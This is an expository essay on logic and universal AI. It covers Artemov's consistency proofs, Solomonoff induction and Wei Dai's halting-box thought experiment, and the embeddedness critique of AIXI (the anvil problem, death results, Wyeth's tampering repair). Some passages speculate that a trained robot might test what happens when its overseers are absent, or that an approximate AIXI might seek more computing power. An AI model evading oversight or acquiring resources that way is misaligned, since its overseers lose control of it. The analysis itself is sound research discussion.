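$$\forall x\ \neg\mathrm{Proof}(x,\, 0{=}1),$$

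which is Cons(PA). To get from "for every x, I prove that x is harmless" to "every x is harmless", Peano Arithmetic would need to trust its own proofs in general, and Löb's theorem rules that out.

Artemov thinks this missing step doesn't matter, because Cons(PA) is too strong. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic also hold in some unintended structures with infinitely large "numbers" after all the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, an infinite number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". It doesn't code a real proof, because real proofs are finite. Artemov concludes that Cons(PA) fails in these structures for a reason unrelated to consistency.

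This argument would count against every general statement in arithmetic. "For all x and y, x + y = y + x" also covers infinite numbers in those structures, but nobody thinks it is too strong a claim about addition. Mathematicians normally read such statements as about the ordinary numbers. On that reading, Cons(PA) means exactly that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

### What a selector proof is worth

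*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) describes a much simpler selector than Artemov's, which works for any theory T with a modest amount of arithmetic. Given a number x, the selector checks whether x codes a proof of a contradiction in T. If x does not, the selector turns this check into a proof that it does not. If x does, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, so the selector uses the contradiction to prove the same statement, even though it is false.

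T can verify that this procedure always produces a proof, even if T is inconsistent. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck had made a similar point in 2019 on a mailing list for logicians, using Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom 0 = 1 as an example. A weak system can prove that this inconsistent theory proves every statement in its own consistency series. A selector proof alone is therefore not evidence that a theory is consistent.

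Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that Heck had misunderstood his proposal. Heck answered that Artemov's argument was just an informal proof of the same weak statement. In his survey, Artemov calls the two-case selector "gerrymandered". He requires a genuine mathematical argument for consistency as well as the formal proof, and points out that Gödel's defenders also rely on informal judgement when they reject Rosser's altered notion of consistency.

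He is right that his own selector is better. It shows that a derivation's lines are true, and a person can recognise this as a reason to believe that they contain no contradiction. But the person gets this reason from understanding the argument and accepting the axioms of Peano Arithmetic. The formal theorem that the selector always succeeds would be just as provable for the two-case trick.

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, makes the weakness precise. For any property that a program can check, a theory T has a selector proof that every number has the property exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then every number has this property". For the property of not coding a contradiction in T, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory proves.

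The same result shows that Peano Arithmetic can't give a selector proof for Peano Arithmetic plus Cons(PA), or for anything stronger. It can give one for some extensions that add weaker consistency statements, so the method isn't completely trivial. Gadsby sees the method as a useful tool for comparing theories and takes no side on whether it proves consistency.

Some of this was familiar before Artemov. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, noted that set theory had long been known to prove that any finite set of its own axioms has a model, and saw no new philosophical insight in the proposal. Grobner traces the technical core to work Pavel Pudlák published in 1986. He still finds selector proofs interesting as a level between checking single cases and proving the general statement, but does not think they challenge Gödel's theorem.

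Artemov also writes that his findings "dismantle the Lucas-Penrose argument", because machines can now verify their own consistency. That goes too far, since Lucas said that people can see the truth of a particular sentence that the machine cannot prove, and Peano Arithmetic still proves neither its Gödel sentence nor Cons(PA).

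## Evidence for a device that no computer could simulate

A logical inductor can become confident that a formal system is consistent without proving it. In *is induction unformalizable?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) described an apparently contrasting case, in which evidence persuades people but can never persuade an ideal reasoner.

### The aliens' box

Aliens tell people on Earth that some laws of physics are not computable. They offer to sell sealed boxes that they say solve the halting problem. The owner can enter one program an hour, and the box reports whether that program ever stops. No computer program can do this correctly for every program. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no fault. Many people are ready to buy.

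An AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It predicts by Solomonoff induction, so it assigns zero probability to such a device existing and attributes the sample's correct answers to "pure chance". Dai concluded that Solomonoff induction does not fully capture what people mean by learning from evidence.

The scientists' tests have limits too. The scientists can confirm that a program stops by running it for long enough, but they need a proof to confirm that it never stops. The aliens' claim covers infinitely many programs, so believing it means going far beyond the evidence.

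### A mixture of every predicting program

Ray Solomonoff proposed his method in 1964 as a rule for continuing any sequence of symbols. Take sequences of 0s and 1s, which can encode any kind of data, and list every program that assigns probabilities to such sequences. If program i is $\ell_i$ bits long and gives the sequence x the probability $P_i(x)$, the mixture M gives x the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} P_i(x).$$

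Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. The next symbol after x is b with probability M(xb)/M(x). Programs that gave a high probability to the data so far therefore have more influence on the next prediction.

Some programs on the list get stuck and never finish a prediction. No program can identify all of these, so the standard version, which the mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous, leaves them in and counts whatever probability they produce. M is not computable, but a program can approach its value for any x from below.

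No program on the list solves the halting problem, so the probability that M assigns to the first n true answers shrinks towards zero as n grows. By its own rule, the AI is right to assign probability zero to a box that answers every question correctly, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

### A lead of at most 1,000 bits

M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. For a program of length $\ell$ that makes predictions P,

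$$M(x) \ge 2^{-\ell} P(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This property is multiplicative dominance. Whatever the data, M gives them at least a fixed fraction of the probability that P gives them.

To turn this into a statement about errors, score each prediction by its log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that came up loses $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is nothing if p was 1, one bit if p was a half, and ten bits if p was 1/1,024. The probabilities of the successive symbols multiply to P(x), so the losses add up to $-\log_2 P(x)$. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

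$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 P(x) + \ell.$$

M's total log loss is therefore never more than 1,000 bits worse than that of a predictor with a 1,000-bit program. After a billion symbols, the difference averages at most a millionth of a bit per symbol. Sterkenburg stresses in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that the bound holds for every sequence, whatever its source. The data could even come from a box that no program can simulate.

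### What the AI should expect from the box

The bound makes the AI's claim of pure chance look wrong. If the scientists work through a standard list of programs for a century, at one question an hour, they get about 877,000 answers. Of the first $2^{20}$ programs on the list, slightly more than a million, some number eventually stop, and writing that number down takes about 20 bits. A program that contains the number can run all $2^{20}$ programs in parallel until that many have stopped, then mark the rest as never stopping. It can therefore print every true answer for the century, although it is only about 20 bits longer than a short fixed program.

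The mixture includes a program for each possible number, so it includes the right one, even though nobody knows which that is. If the fixed part takes 300 bits, M loses at most about 320 bits over the century. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the true answer a probability of a half or less, so this happens at most about 320 times in 877,000. The same short program can also predict what scientists will see when they run the programs, since it can run them first.

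The AI would therefore expect the box to keep giving right answers, even though it assigns zero probability to the box being right forever. A reply to Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that a program can treat the aliens' answers as correct when it predicts whether other programs will stop, so the mixture already contains a predictor that relies on the box.

### The sequence that defeats the predictor

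Dai (2009) raised the subject again on a mailing list, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff induction does not assume a computable universe. He described it as "trying to beat any computable probability distribution", including one that a person uses to think about uncomputable physics. If the person's reasoning is computable, it is already in the mixture. Dai agreed at first that such a person could not win a prediction game against M.

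Two weeks later he described a game that M loses to a program that always guesses 0. In each round, both players guess the next symbol. A being with uncomputable powers works out M's guess and makes the next symbol the opposite.

M is wrong in every round. When M guesses 0, the symbol is 1 and both players are wrong. When M guesses 1, the symbol is 0 and the simple program is right. Dai left out the short proof that M guesses 1 infinitely often. If M eventually guessed 0 forever, the sequence would from then on contain only 1s. Such a sequence is computable, and M's predictions converge to the right symbols on every computable sequence, so M would start guessing 1. The simple program is therefore right infinitely often.

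Yudkowsky answered that the guarantee concerns log loss, where M can fall behind only by a fixed amount. He expected M's estimates to approach 50%, so that each error would add hardly more loss than a 50% prediction would. This is also correct. A predictor that always gives 50% loses exactly one bit per symbol, and by dominance M's total loss exceeds this predictor's by at most some constant c. But M gives the actual symbol at most 50% every time, so it always loses at least one bit. The amounts above one bit therefore total at most c, so they must approach zero, and M's estimates must approach 50%.

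Dominance also implies that 0 and 1 come up about equally often in the long run. If 0s kept making up 60% or more of the sequence, a program that always gave 0 a 60% chance would lose at most 0.971 bits per symbol on average. M loses at least one bit per symbol, so it would eventually fall behind by more than dominance allows. The same reasoning applies to 1s and to any other percentage above 50%.

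| Predictor | Wrong guesses in n rounds | Total log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff mixture | n | Between n and n + c |
| Always certain of 0 | About n/2 | Infinite after the first 1 |
| 50% every time, guessing by coin toss | About n/2 | n |

An error count depends only on which side of 50% each estimate falls, so giving the wrong symbol 50.001% counts the same as giving it 99%. Log loss depends on how much probability the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. The difference matters for betting. A gambler who stakes a dollar on M's guess every round, at even odds, loses a dollar every round. A gambler who splits all her money between the two symbols in proportion to M's estimates always keeps at least $2^{-c}$ of what she started with.

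Dai found a real limit on M as a guide to action, but it gives people no special advantage. The winning player is a one-line program, and it wins only because the adversary works against M. An adversary that could predict a person's guesses would make that person wrong every time too. Dai also acknowledged that M's extra errors are bounded when the data come from a computable source.

### Bets with uncomputable odds

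Dai accepted Yudkowsky's claim about log loss, but only for predictors that state their probabilities as computable numbers. People can also reason with numbers they cannot compute. The busy beaver function BB(n), the longest running time of any halting program of size n, grows faster than any computable function. If a person assigns an event probability 1/BB(100) and a bet on it pays BB(101) dollars, they can see that the bet is good without computing either number.

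Yudkowsky asked for a case without a superintelligent adversary, and Dai offered one. The data consist of BB(1) 1s and a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, then BB(4) 1s and a 0, and so on. In each round, betting on 0 pays 1 if the symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise, while betting on 1 always pays $2^{-100}$. Someone who knows how the sequence works will soon bet on 1 every time, because the next 0 is unimaginably far away.

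An agent using M bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$. Dai argued that it does so at every position that a sufficiently short recipe can specify, such as twice the length of the previous run. Once the numbers are large, the next 0 is never at such a position, because no short recipe can compute one of these busy beaver numbers from the previous one. The agent loses $2^{-100}$ on each of these infinitely many bets, so its losses have no limit.

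Dai did not prove every step, but his argument is plausible. It is a fair objection to M even though the person starts with extra knowledge, because M's supporters often say it can match any computable rival, however well informed. But a program can also prove that one bet is better than another without computing the odds, and Dai wanted machines to reason this way. His example supports a different design for machines, but it does not show that people can do something machines cannot.

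### Digits on a sheet of paper

In another variant, the aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they claim are the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program made of random bits will halt. The digits have no pattern that a program can exploit, and confirming more of them takes rapidly increasing effort. People check a few right away and a few more over the following generations, and every one matches the sheet. They would become more and more confident in the rest. According to the objection, M would give each new digit a 50% chance of matching, however many had already matched.

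The objection is right only if M has never seen the sheet. Suppose the data contain the sheet first and the checked digits afterwards. A short program can treat the sheet as a thousand coin flips and then predict that every checked digit will match it. That program loses 1,000 bits on the sheet and almost nothing after that, so M's total loss is at most 1,000 bits plus a constant. Since the digits have no pattern, M must lose nearly 1,000 bits on the sheet alone. It therefore has only a fixed amount left to lose on the checked digits, and it soon expects them to match. (The standard mixture can fail on some copying patterns that go on forever, but not on this one.)

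If only the people have the sheet, they predict better than M because they have more information. They also believe that the digits nobody will ever check are correct, and M assigns no direct probability to this belief. If the belief is true, they know something about the world that M does not represent, but this knowledge can't improve their predictions of anything they will observe.

### Why a richer prior has the same problem

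Dai looked for a prior (the probabilities a reasoner starts with) that would allow for the aliens' box. He considered a mixture over imaginary machines with a halting box built in, but these machines cannot solve the halting problem for their own kind, so a box that could would have probability zero. He then considered weighting hypotheses by the length of their descriptions in the language of set theory. But the logician Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in that language can define truth for the whole language, so this prior would leave out a device that could decide whether any statement of set theory is true.

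His 2009 post gave a more general argument based on Berry's paradox, in which a phrase like "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twenty words" seems to define that number in under twenty words. For any probability distribution P over infinitely many objects listed in a fixed order, there is a first object whose probability under P is below some extremely small number. This description of the object is short, so a prior that favours everything with a short description should give the object a much higher probability than P does. P is therefore not such a prior.

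Commenters on Dai's later post objected that the description has to include a description of P, which may be long. They also pointed out that Solomonoff's weights count only descriptions from which a program can produce the object. Since M is not computable, there may be no program that can find the object M neglects, so the argument does not contradict any theorem about M. Dai replied that uncomputable physics might make it possible to build a device that finds the object and outputs it.

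He also gave a version that does not depend on how long descriptions are. In a simplified form, let $x_n$ be the first object for which $P(x_n) < 4^{-n}$, and define a new distribution Q that gives probability $2^{-n}$ to $x_n$ for each n. (If the same object comes up for several values of n, it gets the sum.) Then

$$Q(x_n) \ge 2^{-n} > 2^n P(x_n).$$

The ratio grows without limit, so P does not multiplicatively dominate Q. Anyone who can define P can define Q in slightly richer terms, so no definable prior dominates every other definable prior. This diagonal argument is sound, but it applies equally to a person's beliefs if they amount to a definable probability distribution.

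### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Putnam had used a similar construction decades earlier. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to define how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam (1963), in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, argued that no such definition could match "any reasonably good inductive judge". He set two conditions, given here in a slightly simplified form:

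- If the data follow a computable pattern, the method eventually gives the correct next symbol a probability above a half, and continues to do so.
- The method is computable.

No method meets both. For any computable method, we can construct a computable sequence on which it never gives the correct next symbol a probability above a half. At each step, we compute the method's probability that the next symbol is 1. If it is above a half, we make the next symbol 0, and otherwise we make it 1.

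Dai's 2009 game uses the same construction but has a different result for log loss. Putnam's method is computable, so the sequence that defeats it is computable too, and some program predicts that sequence perfectly. The method loses at least one bit per symbol, so it falls behind that program without limit. M never falls behind any program without limit, but it meets only the first of Putnam's conditions. Every predictor that anybody could build can therefore lose to some other program by an unlimited amount.

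Putnam gave the example of a law that objects in prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and he thought patterns like it were irrelevant to science. He may have been right about physicists, but people can notice when the red objects are the ones in prime-numbered positions, and a general theory of learning should allow for that.

### Whether the standard mixture is a method

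In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) asked whether M could avoid Putnam's argument by meeting a weaker form of the second condition. A program can approximate M(x) from below, with estimates that never fall. M also dominates every other mixture or predictor whose probabilities a program can approximate in this way. If these are the only possible methods, M is one of them and does as well as any other, up to a constant.

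A prediction, however, is the ratio M(xb)/M(x), and when estimates of both numbers rise, the estimate of the ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach these predictions from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by adding 0s until the program shows that M gives another 0 a probability above a half, then adding a 1, and repeating. Each run of 0s eventually ends, because M's predictions converge to the correct ones on any sequence that ends in nothing but 0s. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M gives every added 1 a probability below a half, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences.

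Sterkenburg shows that a diagonal argument also defeats methods whose estimates merely settle down eventually, methods that consult a halting box, and methods at every higher level. In practice, anyone who uses M has to stop improving the estimate at some point and make a prediction. If a program determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

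### Whether people escape

Putnam thought that scientists could do better by proposing theories and always using the first one on their list that fits all the data so far. If the data follow a computable pattern and somebody eventually proposes it, scientists will come to accept it and never have to give it up.

A program can follow this rule, but the rule depends on where the theories come from. Sterkenburg points out that no program can list all the computable patterns and nothing else, so a supply of theories guaranteed to include every computable pattern would be uncomputable. Putnam gave his scientists this outside supply but denied it to Carnap's methods. A method that assigns probabilities does just as well with the same supply. People might have a creative intuition that no program can match, but Putnam's argument assumes this without evidence.

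If people's predictions are computable, Putnam's construction gives, for each person, a computable sequence that defeats them, and M's loss exceeds that person's by at most the length of the program that predicts as the person does. For an educated adult, that program might be extremely long. If M started with no data, such a person could have a lower total loss than M for a lifetime, although much of this advantage would come from experience that M could be given too. The limit would still hold for someone who owned one of the aliens' boxes, as long as M also saw the box's answers, because the owner's predictions would still be a computable function of data that both of them have.

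People can give a probability above zero to the hypothesis that the box is right about every program, but the mixture cannot, because each of its terms is a program that predicts data, and no such program contains a halting box. This limit matters to anyone who cares about facts that nobody will ever observe. But some programs in the mixture can reason about halting boxes in the language of set theory, as people do, so believing in the box gives a computable person no lasting advantage in log loss.

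## AIXI and damage to its own hardware

The guarantees for Solomonoff induction apply to a predictor that only observes. An agent also acts, and one bad action can destroy it before it can learn from the mistake. Critics of AIXI argue that it is especially prone to such mistakes because it cannot represent the fact that a physical machine computes its choices. They say that people know not to injure their own heads just to see what happens.

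### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb, and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Its lifetime is m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of the rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

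The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a hypothesis about the environment, written as a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. U is the universal machine that runs it. The formula includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen so far, and it gives a program of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, as in Solomonoff induction. The square brackets contain the total future reward. The sums average over what the environment might do, and each "max" picks the best action given what AIXI will have seen by then.

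Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's history. One is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight of the other, or 80% of the total. AIXI has ten cycles left and will earn a reward of 1 in each if it carries on as usual. It could instead try something new, which would bring a total reward of 13 according to the shorter program but end all reward according to the longer one. The expected reward from trying it is 0.8 × 13 = 10.4, which is more than 10, so AIXI tries it.

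No agent has a higher expected reward over AIXI's own mixture of environments, but Demski and Garrabrant call this result "fairly trivial", since it is almost the definition of AIXI. The guarantees for any single environment are weaker. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Laurent Orseau proved that in some computable environments AIXI never settles into acting optimally.

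Hutter also thinks his theory refutes Lucas's and Penrose's arguments, because they wrongly assume that minds are infallible deductive machines. AIXI treats every conclusion about the world as tentative. But no program can compute AIXI exactly, so it isn't a machine in Lucas's sense, and its abilities don't show what such machines can do.

### A player outside the game

In the formula, the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ enter the program q from outside, so a hypothesis can describe the effects of AIXI's actions but not their causes. The later "max" signs also represent AIXI as continuing to choose the best action in every future cycle, so the formula doesn't allow for a damaged machine that does something else.

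An agent that stands outside its environment like this is called a Cartesian agent, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating her. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) describes a related restriction. AIXI's environment can respond to AIXI's actions but not to the policy behind them, so nothing in the environment can reward or punish AIXI for how it decides.

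Demski and Garrabrant call the video-game player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, an embedded agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She has no fixed screen and controller. She is made of the same material as everything else, so the world can damage her thinking, and she can improve her own thinking.

Their survey divides the problem of understanding Emmy into four parts:

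- how to choose when one's own choice is just another fact about the world
- how to model a world that is bigger than oneself
- how to build or become a more capable successor that keeps the same goals (Löb's theorem causes trouble here)
- how to stop one's own parts from working against each other

Demski and Garrabrant think these complaints matter even though no real computer could run AIXI, because they too want a theory rather than a program to run. They object that AIXI explains good behaviour only for an agent much bigger than its environment, while every real agent is smaller than its environment. An approximation to AIXI would have the same limitation.

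### The anvil

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents Yudkowsky's case against AIXI, with some of Bensinger's own arguments, as a dialogue with an imaginary defender called Xia. The main example is the anvil problem. If engineers could somehow run AIXI on a chip inside a robot and let it design its own experiments, it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

AIXI could learn that the anvil would crush the chip, but Bensinger argued that it could not infer that it would stop remembering and choosing, because its formula assumes that both continue. If it had noticed that its camera lens sometimes gets gritty, it might even expect to see better without the camera. He argued that people avoid this mistake because they think of themselves as one mind among many. They see others die or suffer brain damage and conclude that the same could happen to them.

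Bensinger considered adding hypotheses in which all observations stop, but he thought AIXI would give them too little weight. A program that fits the past and then stops needs an extra instruction for stopping, so some shorter program will fit the same past and continue.

AIXI can represent death. Some programs in its mixture get stuck, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. They proved that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like a state in which it gets zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death as long as some other action could bring reward. If all rewards are negative, the agent seeks death because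 zero reward is the best outcome available.

Martin and colleagues also proved that while AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course falls towards zero, whatever the true chance is. This is because each cycle it survives is evidence against the more dangerous hypotheses. But it may still expect to die if it did something different.

Dropping the anvil would be different, so AIXI might well expect it to be fatal. Bensinger was therefore wrong to think that AIXI cannot conclude that it will die. But these theorems don't guarantee that AIXI would give the danger enough weight. In the example with two programs, AIXI took the risk even though it assigned a 20% probability to the hypothesis under which all reward ends.

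Xia suggests training the robot by punishing it a little whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger had three objections:

- The robot would learn what its trainers think is dangerous, and would miss any danger they overlook.
- Small punishments might not deter it if it suspected that there was a large reward at the bottom of the cliff.
- It would notice that the punishments come from a hand on a button, and might test what happens when nobody is there.

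These are real difficulties for anyone training such a robot, but parents face all of them too.

### Souls, children and pain

Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own hardware. His co-author Cole Wyeth reports that Hutter points out that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly did fine. In a comment on Bensinger's essay, Wyeth adds that Hutter expects an agent to learn to model itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as people see their own hand when they write.

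A false theory of the mind need not make anyone reckless. A woman who believes her soul does her thinking can still learn that a blow to the head leaves her confused and that dead people stop moving. AIXI could learn similar facts about when its actions have effects.

A believer in heaven might find death attractive, though, and readers of the essay disagreed about why believers so rarely act on this. One noted that most religions with a heaven forbid suicide. Another replied that believers also wear helmets and go to hospital when ill, which is much more than the ban requires. Hutter wrote in 2012 that an AIXI robot would probably kill itself if its teachers raised it to expect maximal reward forever after death. He left open whether the robot could learn self-preservation or would need some of it from the start.

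Another reply is that the anvil problem comes from learning by trial and error, not from being a Cartesian agent. Any agent that learns this way can die in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors and doesn't know which one is deadly. Whatever policy it follows, there is a possible world where that policy is likely to kill it. A parent commented under Bensinger's essay that children would constantly maim or kill themselves if adults did not watch them. Hutter also compares AIXI to a child, since it would begin with almost no knowledge of the world and without a teacher "would simply run out of battery".

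Bensinger agreed that children need protection, but he distinguished mistakes caused by too little evidence from mistakes caused by biased starting assumptions. He argued that experience corrects a child's ignorance, but that no evidence can remove AIXI's bias. He added that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI could start without a conception of death and eventually arrive at one.

People also feel pain, an immediate penalty for even small injuries, long before they understand anatomy. Those who cannot feel it injure themselves badly. Some have blinded themselves by poking their eyes to get a reaction, or died jumping off roofs to impress friends. Others walk on a damaged foot until the sores turn septic and they lose the leg. These people presumably know as well as anyone that they are physical things, so their injuries are good evidence that this knowledge is not what mainly keeps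 people safe. But pain doesn't explain why people also avoid painless dangers such as carbon monoxide once somebody has told them about it.

Engineers could give AIXI something like pain by fitting sensors that lower its reward whenever its body is under strain. AIXI wouldn't have to know in advance which object its body is. The results of Martin and colleagues suggest keeping the rewards above zero as a precaution, because otherwise AIXI could prefer death to staying alive.

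### Recomputing what it would have done

Wyeth did not find Hutter's reply convincing at first. People's behaviour changes when surgeons put electrodes into their brains, and observers conclude that thinking is physical. He and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could make the same discovery. They eventually found that they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after actions it would not have chosen.

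The usual definition specifies what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but tampering with the chip can produce other histories. The obvious way to extend the definition is to have AIXI accept the recorded actions as they are and choose the best next one. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game.

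Wyeth's alternative works as follows.

1. AIXI ignores the record of its actions and computes the first action it would have chosen.
2. It adds the first observation and reward that it actually received, computes the second action it would have chosen, and continues in this way up to the present.
3. It then learns from a history that combines these recomputed actions with the real observations and rewards.

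Suppose engineers use a probe to make the robot's arm go right when AIXI would have moved it left. Under the obvious extension, AIXI's history records that it chose right and saw the arm go right, so there is nothing to explain. Under Wyeth's version, the history records that AIXI chose left and saw the arm go right. This happens whenever the probe is on, which gives AIXI evidence that interfering with the chip changes the effects of its choices.

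If the engineers do this often enough without causing harm, and AIXI has plenty of data about ordinary physics, then short programs that describe the physics of the chip will fit AIXI's history well. Those programs would predict that crushing the chip would permanently interfere with AIXI's choices, possibly with zero reward from then on. AIXI would therefore have a strong reason to leave the anvil alone.

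Wyeth proved a precise version of part of this. For any environment and any rule that sometimes replaces the agent's actions with others, one can construct a second environment that behaves like the first but has the replacement rule built in. The repaired AIXI, with tampering, has the same probability of receiving any given sequence of observations and rewards in the first environment as the ordinary AIXI, without tampering, has in the second, so their expected rewards are equal.

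If the original environment is among AIXI's hypotheses and a program can compute the replacement rule, then the second environment is also among them. One of three AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on Bensinger's draft had made a similar point, writing that if one action starts to have the effect of another after cycle 718, that is just another environment, and AIXI can learn it. Wyeth's recomputed history ensures that AIXI has the right evidence to do so.

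Wyeth expects AIXI to treat its own choices as affecting the robot, rather than conclude that physics determines everything the robot does. AIXI can recompute its choices perfectly, but predicting them from the physics of the chip is very hard. The hypothesis that its choices control the robot will therefore predict better, as long as nobody interferes.

The theorem is about tampering. The prediction about the anvil is informal, and it requires engineers to tamper with AIXI safely before it gets near anything dangerous, and AIXI to generalise from brief interference to total destruction. Wyeth also admits that even the repaired AIXI cannot literally believe that its choices depend on a chip, might learn nothing about itself merely from seeing that computers exist, and seems unable to draw conclusions from its own existence.

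A real robot would only approximate AIXI's choices. With more computing power, it might treat its earlier, poorer choices as a kind of tampering and seek even more computing power to prevent such tampering. Wyeth could not prove whether this would happen.

### A trade that requires changing one's own program

Sometimes an agent would benefit from changing itself. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed the Precommitment game to show that AIXI cannot change itself. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots carry small computers and can inspect each other's programs.

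There are two squares and five time steps. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left square with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right square with cargo worth $100. The player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left square hold at the end. Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if it can see that Rob has already committed to the trade. It can't simulate Rob's whole program, so it reads only the first eight of Rob's memory registers. These have to contain, in a fixed format, a short program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next step and then wait. Rob can win like this:

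1. Move to the right square.
2. Rewrite the eight registers in the required format.
3. Drop the $1 cargo while Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Pick up the $100 cargo.
5. Return to the left square.

Since AIXI is not computable, Soares imagined Rob running AIXItl, Hutter's computable version. AIXItl considers only programs up to length l that take at most time t per cycle. It controls one register, which holds Rob's next command, and cannot alter the registers that hold its own program. It never gets the $100, even by accident, however large t and l are and however many times it plays, although a short program with the winning moves written into it gets the money every time.

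Several readers objected that this program wins only because its designer knew the rules, and that a learner that could overwrite its own program would probably wreck itself long before it found the right arrangement. Soares agreed that the winning program is "hardly a rational agent", and he did not have a learner that could win. He argued only that Hutter was wrong to describe AIXItl as superior to every other agent with the same limits on time and length, because this is false once AIXItl is part of the world it acts on. The objection doesn't refute this, since the winning program is an agent within those limits and does better.

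Other readers blamed the way Soares had connected AIXItl to the robot. One proposed letting AIXItl output a whole program. The robot would save a backup of AIXItl, run the new program and then restore the backup. AIXItl could then treat the robot as an external device to program, and might learn to make the trade. Soares thought a variant like this might work, but its behaviour would need new proofs, because the existing proofs rely on AIXItl's program never changing.

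A person in Rob's place would do no better, because people cannot rewrite their own brains in a format that a stranger can check. People make promises credible in other ways, such as signing a contract or leaving a deposit. AIXI could do these things through its ordinary outputs, if Omega accepted them.

Soares also described a more realistic game, in which Omega detects heat. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can find a way to exploit Omega, but only through a long computation that warms him up. If he exploits a cooperating Omega, he gets 3 and Omega gets nothing. If Omega defects, both get 1. AIXItl can't stop running its enormous search, so an Omega that defects whenever Rob heats up will always defect against it, leaving it with 1. A sensible agent would avoid the long computation and get 2.

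One reader suggested that Rob could run hot in every round but usually cooperate, so that his temperature doesn't reveal his choice. If he exploits with probability p, Omega gets 2(1 − p) on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does better by cooperating if p is below one half. Rob then averages 2 + p, more than he would get by staying cool. This works only if Omega can respond to the odds. Soares assumed an Omega that always punishes heat, and AIXItl does fail against that opponent.

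### The model and the people compared with it

The criticism of the formalism is correct, because none of AIXI's hypotheses represents its choices as the output of a machine that can break, and its optimality results don't cover an agent that its environment can rewrite. Demski and Garrabrant add that even for ordinary environments, the known results about AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, though the results about its predictions don't need this assumption. Wyeth's repair reduces the practical danger, but it does so by treating damage to the chip as a fact about the outside world.

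The claim that people do better has much weaker support. Nobody can run AIXI, so no experiment compares the two. The usual comparison is between an AIXI that knows almost nothing and an adult who has pain, inherited fears and years of other people's warnings. An adult facing the anvil would also have seen many things crushed. Bensinger is right to distinguish ignorance from bias, but his anvil argument requires that the bias would cause the fatal choice even after AIXI had comparable experience, and he did not show that it would.

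Two examples from the discussion of his essay suggest that AIXI could learn a lot about damage to its hardware from experience. In one, AIXI runs on several machines in different cities that share their data. Whenever somebody destroys a machine, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. It could learn this like any other regularity, and it would have reason to protect the remaining machines if it earned more reward with them.

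In the other scenario, several copies of AIXItl share a room, with mirrors, cameras and access to each other's observations and rewards. After a long time, one of them might find that the simplest explanation of its own observations is that it is a machine like the others. An anvil then falls on one copy, and the rest receive only garbage from it. Another reader objected that a surviving copy would experience this only as new input, since its own observations would continue. That is true, but people also learn about death by watching it happen to someone else.

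## Predicting one's own actions and one's copies

Wyeth's repair lets AIXI learn that tampering with its chip changes the effects of its choices, but AIXI still can't treat the chip as the source of those choices. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses contains an exact model of AIXI or of a twin, another agent that runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs.

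### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

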